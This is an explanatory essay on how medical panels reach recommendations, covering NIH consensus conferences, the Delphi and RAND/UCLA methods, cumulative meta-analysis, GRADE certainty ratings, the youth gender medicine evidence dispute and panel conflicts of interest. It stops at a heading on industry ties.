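The format combined a trial, a scientific meeting and a town meeting. Experts gave evidence, members of the public could question them, and a panel with no stake in the topic reached a verdict. NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program* gives the schedule in its final form:

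| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| About six weeks before | The panel received a systematic review from an outside research centre |
| Day 1 and the morning of day 2 | About 21 speakers presented evidence and took questions; three of them summarised the review |
| Afternoon and evening of day 2 | The panel wrote a draft statement |
| Day 3 | The panel presented the draft, heard comments, revised it in private and met the press; the NIH put it online |
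| About six weeks later | The NIH released the final text, after corrections of wording and fact only |

The NIH's 12 to 16 panellists were unpaid. People could not serve if they worked for the federal health department, had a financial or research interest in the topic, or had ever published or publicly stated an opinion on it. The National Academies let people with strong opinions serve, while the NIH wanted them as speakers instead.

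In its early years the programme also tried "balanced" panels, with equal numbers of advocates on each side. Baratz's *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program* cites a complaint that these panels' discussions tended to "degenerate into unconstructive debate". Neutral panellists argued less, but because they knew less about the topic they depended heavily on the planning committee of NIH staff and outside experts, which wrote the questions, recommended the speakers and nominated the panel.

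The planners of a conference on Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous childhood illness, left out the question of whether aspirin was linked to the illness because they thought science could not yet answer it. Audience members and some panellists were unhappy with the omission, and the panel added a brief passage about it. Within a year, another federal health agency issued a fairly definitive statement about aspirin.

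Politics could also put a topic on the agenda. In 1980, NIH staff judged liver transplantation "still largely an experimental procedure". The NIH held a conference on it anyway in 1983, after press coverage of sick children and pressure from Congress. Insurers were unlikely to pay for a treatment that the panel called experimental, but the panel's statement did not discuss payment. The scholars Markle and Chubin, cited by Baratz, thought the question of payment had still shaped the statement in ways the participants did not admit.

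### The criticisms of 1990

The NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academies, to suggest improvements. The Institute's *Consensus Development at the NIH* (1990) lists the criticisms made by then. Critics said that some panels had received incomplete data or read too much into them, and that some had made recommendations without evidence. They also complained of bias in the choice of panellists and speakers, of a vocal few dominating the discussion, and of "grueling night sessions" that sometimes lasted into the early hours and led to hurried conclusions.

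Critics also thought panels suppressed minority views. Only two statements from more than 75 conferences had included a minority opinion. Panels may have agreed that often, since the NIH chose topics it thought the evidence could settle. But a tired panel with a press conference the next day also had good reason not to reopen an argument.

The 1984 conference on cholesterol shows how a panel can go beyond its evidence. The panel recommended a diet lower in fat and cholesterol for all Americans over the age of two, but one of the main trials had tested a cholesterol-lowering drug in men at high risk of heart disease. The drug cut heart attacks and deaths from heart disease by about 19%, but the slight reduction in deaths from all causes could have been due to chance. One critic, Ahrens, objected to extending this result to women, children and people at low risk. The diet may still have been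 good advice, but the trial could not establish that.

In the Institute of Medicine's *Recommendations for Program Function*, the committee proposed several remedies:

- Statisticians should pool the studies before the panel meets, where the data allow it.
- Speakers should present evidence in a standard format, with a grade for its quality.
- Panels should agree on a definition of consensus before they start, and state how much agreement they reached.
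- Statements should include well-reasoned minority opinions, and say so when there are none.

It also suggested assigning one panellist to act as devil's advocate. The committee followed its own advice when it could not agree on whether a panel's chair should help plan the conference, reporting that a majority was in favour and some members were not. It did less well at avoiding haste, since it met for just one day and an evening.

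The Institute of Medicine's *Recommendations for Program Structure* objected to the programme's narrow focus on safety and effectiveness, because doctors, patients and insurers also had to consider cost, access and ethics. The committee preferred fewer and better conferences if the NIH could not afford to cover these topics. Later panels received a systematic review in advance, which met one of the committee's main demands, but they still had only an afternoon and an evening to write their statements.

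### Did the conferences change anything?

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, checked hospital records for changes in the procedures that early conferences had covered. According to a Columbia University lecture on their evaluation, the programme was moderately successful at reaching the right doctors but mostly failed to change what they did.

A lack of change in practice after a conference does not necessarily mean that doctors rejected its advice. Jacoby, in *Sponsorship and Role of Consensus Development Programs within National Health Care Systems*, notes that most doctors already followed the main recommendation on treating breast cancer before the conference on it. The 1980 conference on caesarean sections did change practice. Obstetricians were already worried about the rising number of operations, and their professional body had suggested the topic.

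Jacoby also blames panels that avoided the difficult cases. The American panel on coronary bypass surgery gave firm advice only on patients who clearly did or did not need the operation, and said little about the common cases in between. A British panel on the same operation gave much more detailed advice, although half its members were not clinicians. British surgeons were doing slightly more than 10 bypass operations per 100,000 people, compared with over 80 in the United States, so the British panel had a more obvious problem to solve. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference in advice came from the panels themselves.

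According to Jacoby, the NIH also cancelled a planned conference on PET scanning, a costly imaging technique, when it became clear that the panel would advise against using it in ordinary care. If so, the published statements give too favourable a picture of the technologies the programme considered. Clinics went on to market the scans, and an Israeli conference concluded that PET was not ready for clinical use.

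The programme later slowed to about three conferences a year, according to an NIH handout. By then the NIH reserved the name "consensus development conference" for topics where the evidence was strong but doctors were not yet using it. Where the evidence was weak or contradictory, it held a "state-of-the-science conference" in the same format, to warn doctors and guide research.

The NIH closed the programme in 2013, explaining that other organisations now reviewed medical evidence. Its successor, Pathways to Prevention, looks for gaps in research. In *Lost in Translation*, Olszewski (2018) describes how NIH administrators struggled throughout the programme's history to change medical practice without overriding doctors' professional autonomy, and succeeded only to varying degrees.

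### Delphi: opinions without a meeting

In the 1950s, researchers at RAND had tried to solve the problem of dominant speakers when they developed the Delphi method to forecast political, military and technological events. An organiser sends experts a questionnaire, which they answer anonymously. The organiser tabulates the answers, sends the results back and asks everyone to answer again. The rounds continue until opinions converge or stop changing.

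Convergence in a Delphi study is weak evidence that the answer is right, especially if participants do not have to give reasons. Suppose ten surgeons estimate how often an operation causes a serious infection, and their answers range from 2% to 20% with a median of 5%. The surgeon who said 20% sees that she is far from the others and may lower her figure. She may have misread the question, or she may know about a group of patients the others have forgotten. If she does know about such patients but moves to 6% just to fit in, the group loses that information.

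### The RAND/UCLA method

In the mid-1980s, researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, added a meeting to the Delphi method. They wanted to measure how often doctors performed procedures on unsuitable patients and failed to offer them to suitable ones. Trials rarely cover the full range of patients doctors see, so the researchers combined trial evidence with experts' judgement about particular cases.

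*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains that a research team reviews the literature and lists the kinds of patient who might have the procedure being assessed. One entry might be a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries, a moderately weakened heart and a low surgical risk. Lists have ranged from about 200 entries to over 3,000.

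Each panellist first rates every scenario from 1 to 9, alone and at home. A 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. Panellists must ignore cost. They then meet for a day or two, and each receives a sheet showing their own ratings beside the spread of everyone's. A moderator leads a discussion of the scenarios they disagree on, and then each panellist rates the whole list again individually.

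The median of the second ratings determines the result:

- 1 to 3: the procedure is inappropriate.
- 4 to 6: its value is uncertain.
- 7 to 9: it is appropriate.

If the panel disagrees, the scenario counts as uncertain whatever the median. For example, nine ratings of 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9 have a median of 8, so the procedure counts as appropriate. Ratings of 1, 1, 2, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9 also have a median of 8, but a third of the panel thinks the procedure would do harm, so the scenario counts as uncertain.

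Nobody pushes a RAND/UCLA panel to agree. The discussion is meant to show whether a difference comes from real clinical disagreement or from fatigue and misunderstanding. The panel can finish with a list of disputes instead of the text that an NIH panel had to produce. The method does lose some information, because a rating of 5 can mean either that benefits and harms are about equal or that the panellist cannot tell, and a doctor might want to know which.

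In an optional third round, panellists rate whether an appropriate procedure is also necessary, meaning that it would be improper not to offer it. Researchers use these ratings to look for patients who should have had the procedure but did not.

### Would another panel agree?

*The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse* (Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues, 1998) tested the method by running it three times each on hysterectomy and on operations to restore blood flow to the heart. Specialist societies nominated experts, and for each procedure the researchers randomly drew three panels of nine to rate it, keeping a mix of disciplines.

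The three heart panels agreed on whether the operation was inappropriate in 94 to 96% of scenarios, and the hysterectomy panels agreed in 70 to 88%. These figures look better than they are, because panels that rarely call anything inappropriate will agree most of the time by chance. If two panels each picked 5% of scenarios at random to call inappropriate, they would still agree on about 90% of the list (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

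The kappa statistic corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two panels in the example agreed on 95% of scenarios, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47. Shekelle and colleagues found a kappa of 0.52 for inappropriate heart operations and 0.51 for inappropriate hysterectomies. Kappa for necessary heart operations was 0.83, so the panels were much more consistent about who needed heart surgery than about who should not have it.

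The researchers then applied each panel's criteria to real patients. The share of operations judged inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, so one panel's figure could be twice another's. The share judged necessary varied by 20%. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the criteria may help compare groups of patients but should not by themselves decide an individual's care.

Fitch and colleagues attribute the hysterectomy panels' lower agreement to weaker evidence. This is plausible, but the kappas for inappropriate use were almost identical, so the test supports this explanation less clearly than the raw percentages suggest. Meeting may also matter less than expected. Panels that rated only by mail agreed with panels that met about as well as Shekelle's panels had agreed with each other.

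### Who sits on the panel, and what they read

Selecting panels at random from one list shows how much their results vary by chance, but panels can also differ systematically. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) reviewed 22 studies of differences between individual panellists and 30 studies of differences between groups. People who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than colleagues who do not. People whose own work is subject to a performance standard are more critical of that standard. Beyond specialty, Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence that the make-up of a panel mattered. They recommended mixing specialties because a mixed panel can consider a wider range of opinions.

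*An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement within clinical guideline development groups* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) describes an English experiment that complicates this advice. Its 16 groups comprised 135 general practitioners and 42 mental health professionals, who rated talking therapies and antidepressants for irritable bowel syndrome, chronic fatigue syndrome and chronic back pain. Some groups contained only general practitioners, and others also included mental health professionals. The researchers gave some groups a literature review, and told some to assume realistic resources and others ideal ones. Members rated each treatment alone, then again after a meeting with a facilitator.

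The groups' judgements matched the research evidence in only 51% of 192 scenarios. A literature review made a match more likely, and the assumption about resources made no difference. Groups of general practitioners alone matched the evidence more often than mixed groups did. This experiment therefore gives no reason to expect a wider range of opinion to bring a panel closer to the research, though a wider range has other benefits, such as acceptance among the professions that must follow the advice.

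Groups were also more likely to follow the evidence when it fitted what clinicians already believed. This is a serious weakness, since a panel is most useful when the evidence contradicts common practice. A panel may sometimes be right to depart from the evidence, because clinicians may have good reason to think that a trial's patients were unlike their own. But readers can judge that reason only if the panel writes it down.

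### Thirteen years late

In 1992, Elliott Antman, Thomas Chalmers and colleagues compared three decades of expert advice on heart attacks with the trials the experts could have consulted. They used cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials one at a time in the order they appeared, rather than pooling them all at once as an ordinary meta-analysis does. Recalculating the result after each trial shows when the evidence for a treatment first became convincing.

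*Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992), a companion paper by much the same team, applied the technique to streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Researchers ran 33 trials of it between 1959 and 1988. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the pooled odds of death were 26% lower with the drug. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from an 8% to a 41% reduction, so it did not include zero. The next 25 trials narrowed this range without much changing the estimate. They enrolled 34,542 patients, 93% of the total, after the pooled results had already favoured the drug.

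Textbooks and review articles lagged years behind the trial evidence. The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* quotes the comparison's finding that more than half the experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs, even for specific patients, until 13 years after pooling the trials could have shown that the drugs worked. For drugs that stop clots from forming, such as aspirin, the delay was 10 years. Some experts also continued to recommend treatments that had no effect on deaths or might increase them.

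The experts could not have done this analysis in 1973 as easily as the comparison implies. An American social scientist coined the term "meta-analysis" only in 1976, and doctors mostly adopted the method in the 1980s. Recalculating after every trial also makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance. Using a stricter threshold, *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) dates clear evidence of streptokinase's benefit to 1977, after 15 trials. That shortens the delay to about 10 years, which is still a long time to overlook a treatment that prevents deaths.

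### How reviews mislead

Egger and Davey Smith wrote mainly about magnesium, another treatment for heart attacks. By 1990, seven small trials together showed a large fall in deaths that easily passed the stricter threshold. In 1993, an updated meta-analysis described magnesium as "effective, safe, simple and inexpensive" and called for doctors to start using it immediately. A very large trial later found no benefit.

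Doctors waited for very large trials before they widely recommended streptokinase, and patients missed an effective treatment in the meantime. The same caution with magnesium would have protected patients from a useless treatment. Doctors could not tell from a pooled result alone whether a treatment worked, but they had more reason for doubt when the trials were small, since small trials with disappointing results are easy to leave unpublished.

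Reviewers can also pool bad studies. Baratz cites a team led by Levitt that re-examined five of the papers behind the NIH's 1985 statement in favour of chemotherapy for breast cancer. The team found problems in the statistics or the conduct of the trials. They did not check the panel's other papers, so they had reason to doubt the panel's care but had not shown that its conclusion was wrong.

Reviews also go out of date. The James Lind Library's commentators wrote in 2009 that no organisation had solved this problem, including the Cochrane Collaboration, whose founders had used the 1992 comparison to argue for its creation.

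### What the panel still decides

Today a review team typically searches for the studies, appraises them and estimates a treatment's effects, and a panel then makes the recommendation. Fitch and colleagues allow at least six months of effort for a new literature review, far more than any panellist could manage before a meeting. Dividing the work this way also keeps specialists on the panel from choosing which studies it sees.

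The panel must still use a good deal of judgement. Suppose a review finds that, for every 1,000 patients, a drug prevents 10 heart attacks and causes 6 serious bleeds. The reviewers can estimate both numbers, but the panel must judge how many bleeds are worth accepting to prevent one heart attack, which trials cannot measure. Patients may weigh the two differently from their doctors. The panel must also decide whether the results apply to people outside the trials, as the cholesterol panel did, and whether hospitals can afford the treatment.

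Some of this judgement comes before the review starts. Whoever writes the question decides which patients and outcomes count, and a review that covers deaths but not pain may leave a panel with little to say about a painful operation. Panels therefore need some influence over the question, but should settle it before anyone knows the answer. Under GRADE, the medical rating system, panels are supposed to record their later judgements separately from their rating of the evidence.

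### Can AI do the reviewing?

Language models could speed up the slowest parts of a review, such as screening thousands of abstracts and copying results out of papers. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well they screen abstracts. If 50 of 10,000 abstracts describe relevant trials, a program that rejects every abstract is 99.5% accurate but finds none of those trials. A better test would count the relevant trials a model misses and check whether adding them changes the pooled estimate, since missing one large trial can matter more than missing ten small ones.

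Faster screening would help most with keeping reviews up to date. It would not have prevented the magnesium error, because even a model that finds every published trial has no access to the unpublished ones. A model that is good at finding studies may also not be good at judging how far to trust them. Under the approach in the IPCC's workshop material, people would make that judgment.

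## How GRADE rates evidence and recommendations

Once a panel has a systematic review, it must decide how far to trust each result and how firmly to advise doctors. Guideline bodies used to grade evidence differently, so the same letter or number could mean different things in two guidelines. In 2000, a group of researchers began working informally on a common system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations from over 20 countries now use or endorse it. The BMJ has asked clinical guideline authors to prefer it since 2006, as Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues noted in *GRADE* (2008).

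GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, two judgements that older systems could blur. Raters judge certainty for each outcome, not for the treatment as a whole. For example, there might be high-certainty evidence that a drug prevents heart attacks but only low-certainty evidence about its effect on tiredness. Certainty means how sure the raters are that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold, or within a chosen range.

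### From study type to final rating

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. Evidence from observational studies starts at low, because of possible hidden differences between patients. Raters then look for five problems, each of which can lower the rating:

- Risk of bias: the researchers ran the studies in ways that could distort the results, for example by letting patients know which treatment they were getting.
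- Inconsistency: the studies found clearly different effects, and the reviewers cannot explain why.
- Indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those the panel is asking about. The NIH cholesterol panel had this problem when it based dietary advice on a drug trial.
- Imprecision: the confidence interval is so wide that it includes effects with different implications for patients.
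- Publication bias: studies with disappointing results are probably missing.

A flaw in one study does not automatically lower the rating. In *Core GRADE 4*, part of a series that simplifies the system, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) advise raters to check how much weight the weaker studies carry in the pooled result. If it is more than about 55 to 65%, raters should usually lower the certainty. Otherwise they should compare the results of the stronger and weaker studies. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, three trials at low risk of bias found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by one day, while six weaker trials found a reduction of 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the stronger trials and did not lower the rating. If the two groups of trials had agreed, the reviewers could have used all nine.

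Publication bias is harder to judge because raters have to guess at studies they cannot see. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, which judged 38 of them positive and 36 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published, but 22 of the others were not, and 11 more were published as though they were positive. A doctor reading the journals would therefore have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive. Raters rarely have a regulator's files to compare with the journals, so they look for warning signs, such as a set of small trials all funded by industry.

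Raters can also raise the rating of observational evidence that has no serious problems, for reasons such as a large effect. If a treatment more than doubles a risk or cuts it by more than half, raters can consider moving up one level. If it multiplies the risk by more than five or cuts it by more than 80%, they can consider moving up two. Hidden differences between patients are unlikely to explain effects that large. For example, observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts. An effect of that size would raise the certainty from low to moderate.

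Another reason is a dose-response gradient, in which larger doses produce larger effects. A gradient can mislead, though. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but heavier coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists a third reason, which applies when any remaining bias would have made the effect look smaller. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and those patients still do better than the rest, the drug's true benefit is probably larger than the studies show.

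The evidence ends up at one of four levels, which come with suggested wording:

| Certainty | What it means | How to report a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate | The treatment improves the outcome |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | The treatment likely improves the outcome |
| Low | The true effect may well be substantially different | The treatment may improve the outcome |
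| Very low | The estimate is a very poor guide to the true effect | We are very uncertain whether the treatment improves the outcome |

Unlike the IPCC's "likely", the word in this table has no probability attached to it.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 untreated patients have a stroke within five years. Several well-run trials of a new drug give a pooled relative risk of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.04. Multiplying each figure by the baseline risk gives the expected number of strokes among 1,000 treated patients:

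- Best estimate: 100 × 0.80 = 80 strokes, or 20 fewer.
- Lower end of the interval: 100 × 0.62 = 62 strokes, or 38 fewer.
- Upper end: 100 × 1.04 = 104 strokes, or 4 more.

The trials have no other problems, so only imprecision can lower the rating. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tells raters to start by choosing a threshold. If they ask whether the drug has any effect at all, the threshold is zero. The interval includes zero, so they would lower the certainty by one level and report that the drug "likely" prevents strokes.

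Raters can also ask whether the effect is big enough to matter, using a minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. If the best estimate is larger than this, they rate their certainty that the benefit is important. If it is smaller, they rate their certainty that the drug makes little or no difference. They lower the rating if the interval crosses the threshold, usually by two levels if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

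| Smallest difference that matters, per 1,000 | What the raters assess | What the interval includes | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Important benefit | Important benefit and important harm | Low |
| 10 | Important benefit | Important benefit and trivial effects | Moderate |
| 25 | Little or no effect | Trivial effects and important benefit | Moderate |
| 40 | Little or no effect | Trivial effects only | High |

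Two panels could review the same trials and agree on how many strokes the drug prevents, yet one could report that it may have an important benefit and the other that it certainly has no benefit worth having. They would disagree about how many strokes a drug must prevent to be worth taking. Because a stroke is so serious, most patients would probably choose a low number.

The certainty rating also depends on baseline risk. Among patients with a risk of 20 per 1,000, the same relative risk means 4 fewer strokes per 1,000, with a range from about 8 fewer to 1 more. If 10 is the smallest difference that matters, there is high certainty that the drug makes little or no difference to these patients, even though it likely helps the higher-risk group.

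The choice of threshold is therefore very important, and panels often have little evidence about what patients want. In a second review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 6 to 52. Guyatt and colleagues note that raters would lower the certainty if they required at least 10 fewer deaths per 1,000, but not if they required 5. A panel that picks its threshold after seeing the interval could therefore get almost any rating it wants. Panels could prevent this with little effort by writing down the threshold before the review begins.

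### From certainty to a recommendation

A strong recommendation for a treatment means the panel expects nearly all well-informed patients to choose it. A conditional recommendation, sometimes called weak, means the panel expects most to choose it but a minority to decline, usually because they value the outcomes differently. Panels can also make strong or conditional recommendations against a treatment.

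To choose between a strong and a conditional recommendation, the panel weighs the benefits against the harms and burdens, and considers how certain the evidence is and how much patients' preferences vary. Suppose a drug that prevents strokes makes 50 in 1,000 patients mildly nauseous. Most people would accept the nausea to avoid a stroke, so the panel might make a strong recommendation. If the drug prevented brief headaches instead, many patients would refuse it, and the recommendation should be conditional even if the trial numbers were the same.

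Cost can also change the advice, since money spent on one drug is not available for another. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) lists resource use among four main factors. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) treats cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity as secondary factors that matter mostly when a panel advises a whole health service. The GRADE Working Group expects panels to record a judgement on each factor and the evidence behind it, so readers can tell whether a panel rejected a drug for its harms or its price.

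### Strong advice on weak evidence

Panels should rarely make a strong recommendation when certainty is low. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that a panel unsure how large the benefits and harms are can hardly be sure that one outweighs the other.

A panel can sometimes make a strong recommendation on weak evidence. *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, guidance from the guideline-writing platform MAGICapp, describes five situations in which a panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. For example, patients who bleed into the brain while taking the blood thinner warfarin may die without treatment, so a panel can strongly recommend plasma or vitamin K to reverse the drug even though the evidence of benefit is weak.

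Panels go well beyond such emergencies. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* counted the recommendations in one suite of national guidelines:

| Certainty of evidence | Strong recommendations | Conditional recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| High | 24 | 1 |
| Moderate | 31 | 11 |
| Low | 18 | 29 |
| Very low | 60 | 7 |
| No studies | 18 | 3 |

Of the 151 strong recommendations, 96 (64%) were based on low-certainty evidence, very low-certainty evidence or none. Panels made strong recommendations 38% of the time when the evidence was low-certainty and 90% of the time when it was very low-certainty, the reverse of what GRADE's developers intended. Some of this may be reasonable, since three of the five guidelines that had no strong recommendations based on better evidence dealt with emergencies such as sudden heavy bleeding in surgery. The other two covered clinical risk in pregnancy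 and nutrition screening in hospitals, which are harder to defend as emergencies.

Alexander and colleagues found in 2014 that World Health Organization (WHO) panels often made strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence. *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* gives examples of why panels do this. The WHO has recommended investing in rural infrastructure so that health workers and their families can live decently. Few people would wait for a trial before agreeing, and it is not obvious that GRADE adds anything to such advice. Panels may also worry that governments and insurers will ignore a conditional recommendation. But if they use "strong" for that reason, doctors can no longer take the word to mean that nearly all informed patients would agree.

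### How reliable are the ratings?

In 2012, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues pointed out in *From the Trenches* that researchers had written a lot about GRADE but had rarely tested it. In 2013, Mustafa and colleagues tested whether different people give the same evidence the same rating, and concluded that the ratings were reproducible.

Review teams can still disagree about which studies are at high risk of bias because they set different thresholds before they start. *Core GRADE 4* compares three reviews that each used a checklist. A review of stomach-bleeding prevention needed only one serious problem to rate a study as high risk, a review of red meat needed two out of seven, and a review of antipsychotic drugs and fractures needed three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two problems reasonable and anything higher questionable. They admit that nobody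 knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, so there may never be a correct threshold.

Raters could agree perfectly and still be wrong. If the ratings are valid, high-certainty estimates should change less than low-certainty ones as new studies appear. Gartlehner and colleagues examined this in 2015 and concluded that the grades predicted stability poorly. Stability is an imperfect test, because an estimate from biased studies will also stay the same if later researchers repeat the bias. Still, it is the closest available check of the ratings against later results, and the finding is a good reason not to treat a "high" rating as a guarantee.

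### Does GRADE undervalue other evidence?

*Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that critics have long objected to starting trials at high certainty and observational studies at low. Some of the most important questions in public health will never be tested in a trial. Suppose an air pollutant raises the risk of death by 10%. That could mean thousands of deaths in a large country, but however many careful studies find the effect, it is too small for raters to increase the certainty because of its size. They would need a dose-response gradient or the argument about remaining bias.

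The developers' main defence is that hidden differences between patients could distort any observational study. For instance, observational studies suggested that hormone therapy after the menopause protected the heart, but trials did not confirm this. They also say that the starting level can change, and that some questions don't need a comparison group. For example, only people who have a colonoscopy can suffer its complications. A study of more than 97,000 patients found perforations in 0.85 per 1,000, and Guyatt and colleagues count this as high-certainty evidence.

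GRADE has no separate category for knowledge of how a treatment works. Its developers allow for some of the clearest cases, such as adrenaline for anaphylactic shock, whose benefit nobody has tested in a formal study because patients usually did so badly without it and recover so quickly with it. This allowance does not cover treatments with a well-understood mechanism but a less dramatic effect. Some public health panels have justified strong recommendations by citing models of how a drug moves through the body, or data from existing health programmes, which suggests that the official rating had left out evidence they trusted. It is less clear that GRADE should change, since a convincing mechanism can also make people overlook a treatment's lack of benefit.

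A related complaint is that a neat label makes a judgement look like a measurement. In a reply to Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues' *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025), one reader argued that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. GRADE's developers accept that ratings involve judgement, and they ask raters to state their reasons so that others can disagree with a particular step. This helps people who read the full evidence table, but not a patient or minister who sees only the word "moderate".

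### Core GRADE

By 2025, users had to sort through 20 years of GRADE articles, some of them out of date. Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada, one of the system's original developers, and his colleagues published a seven-part series in the BMJ that reduced the system to what they considered its essentials. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) limits the series to comparing alternative treatments and making recommendations for individual patients.

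The series turns many decisions into flowcharts and drops some options. Raters choose between two thresholds, zero and the minimal important difference, and no longer need to distinguish small, moderate and large effects. They can raise the rating of observational evidence for two reasons instead of three, because the series drops the argument about remaining bias. These changes should make GRADE easier to learn, but they may not make its ratings more accurate.

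The GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed Core GRADE. Its official manual is the GRADE Book, which Cochrane (2025) described as making major changes based on decision thresholds. The group discourages modified versions of GRADE because it set out to end the confusion caused by having so many rating systems. Guideline bodies now have two sets of instructions from overlapping groups of experts, and should at least say which set they followed.

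### What "low certainty" means: youth gender medicine

A low rating means that a treatment's effect is uncertain, not that the treatment fails. In the stroke example, the panel with a threshold of 3 had low certainty that the drug had an important benefit, but the drug might still have been excellent. Only the panel with a threshold of 40 could say with confidence that the drug made no important difference, and it needed precise evidence to do so. Researchers need good studies to show that a treatment does not work, just as they do to show that it works.

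This distinction became politically important in 2025. Guyatt and others at McMaster reviewed the research on treatments for gender dysphoria, the distress people can feel when their sex and gender identity conflict. According to gidmk's *A Fight Over Evidence-Based Medicine And Gender Affirming Care*, the work was funded by the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, a group sceptical of medical treatment for minors. The team published two of the reviews in January, and The Advocate reported that they had found only evidence of low or very low certainty. Guyatt said this was no reason to ban the treatments: "Low-quality evidence doesn't mean it doesn't work. It means we don't know."

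Gender Clinic News' *Activist-biased medicine?* quotes a statement that Guyatt and his colleagues issued on 14 August. They feared that others would use their findings to justify denying puberty blockers and hormones, and called it "unconscionable" to forbid clinicians from providing this care. They argued that respecting patients' autonomy matters most when certainty is low. SEGM replied that this seemed to give patients a right to demand any treatment, whatever its risks. Guyatt told Mother Jones that this was "nonsense" and that the team had never said anything like it.

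The statement also called the treatments medically necessary. Hughes wrote *Open Letter to McMaster University* on behalf of Genspect Canada, a campaign group that opposes such care for minors, and asked the university to withdraw the phrase. She wrote that Guyatt had admitted in an interview that he signed the statement without reading it carefully. McMaster said it had no plans to change the text.

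The ratings support neither the claim that the treatments are necessary nor the claim that they are useless. Under GRADE, evidence this weak would normally lead to a conditional recommendation, for or against, which leaves room for individual decisions. Someone who wants a ban therefore needs a further argument, such as that the likely harms are too serious or that minors cannot properly consent. Those who rely on autonomy have to explain how it applies to a 14-year-old whose parents share the decision. Mother Jones points out that many standard treatments, including cancer drugs, also have weak evidence, so a low rating alone cannot justify a ban. But a patient with a fatal cancer may accept risks that other patients would not.

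Supporters of the treatments have also gone beyond the evidence. According to Gender Clinic News' *Which way to go*, Guyatt told the BMJ that the Endocrine Society, whose 2017 guideline covers hormone treatment, had sometimes paired strong recommendations with weak evidence. He also said the reviews behind the guideline had not considered the treatments' effect on gender dysphoria itself, arguably the most important outcome.

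Others dispute the reviews. *Critically appraising the Cass report* judged every systematic review behind a 2024 report on youth gender services in England to be at high risk of bias, partly because of unexplained departures from their protocols. In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services published an overview of existing systematic reviews, using methods recommended by Cochrane to search for reviews from 2015 to February 2025 (*Appendix 4 to Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria*, 2025). An overview can show whether review teams reached similar ratings, but teams that read the same few studies will tend to agree, so more reviews do little to reduce the uncertainty without better primary research.

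## Conflicts of interest on panels

The society that paid for McMaster's reviews of youth gender medicine was already sceptical of medical treatment for minors. The ratings could still be right, but readers who cannot check them have to decide how much the funding should matter. They face the same problem with many medical panels, whose members often have ties to the companies that sell the treatments being assessed.

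*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* quotes a definition of a conflict of interest as a past, current or expected interest that creates a significant risk of inappropriately influencing someone's judgement. Under this definition, a person can have a conflict and still judge fairly.

### Financial, institutional and intellectual conflicts

A panellist has a financial conflict if, for example, she owns shares in an affected company, consults for it or gives paid talks about its products. Such a conflict can influence her even if she is honest. In *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry*, Cosgrove and Krimsky (2012) cite research showing that even small gifts make people feel obliged to give something back. They also argue that working with companies can create a "pro-industry habit of thought".

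In the earlier stroke example, a consultant to the drug's maker might sincerely argue that a reduction of 10 strokes per 1,000 patients matters, while a colleague sets the threshold at 25. If the panel adopts the consultant's threshold, the finding changes from "likely makes little or no difference" to "likely has an important benefit", although the trial data are the same.

In an institutional conflict, the interest belongs to the body that runs the panel or employs its members. A medical society that depends on drug company donations could choose questions that are safe for its donors, or panellists who are sympathetic to them, even if the panellists receive no money themselves.

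People with intellectual conflicts have a stake in being right. They may have built a career on a theory, or may want a guideline to cite their research because this helps them win grants. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, an article by critics of those guidelines, argues that such interests make it harder to assess research fairly. Intellectual and financial conflicts can overlap. A radiologist who recommends routine breast screening may believe in it because of her training, but her profession also earns money from it.

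### How common are ties to industry?

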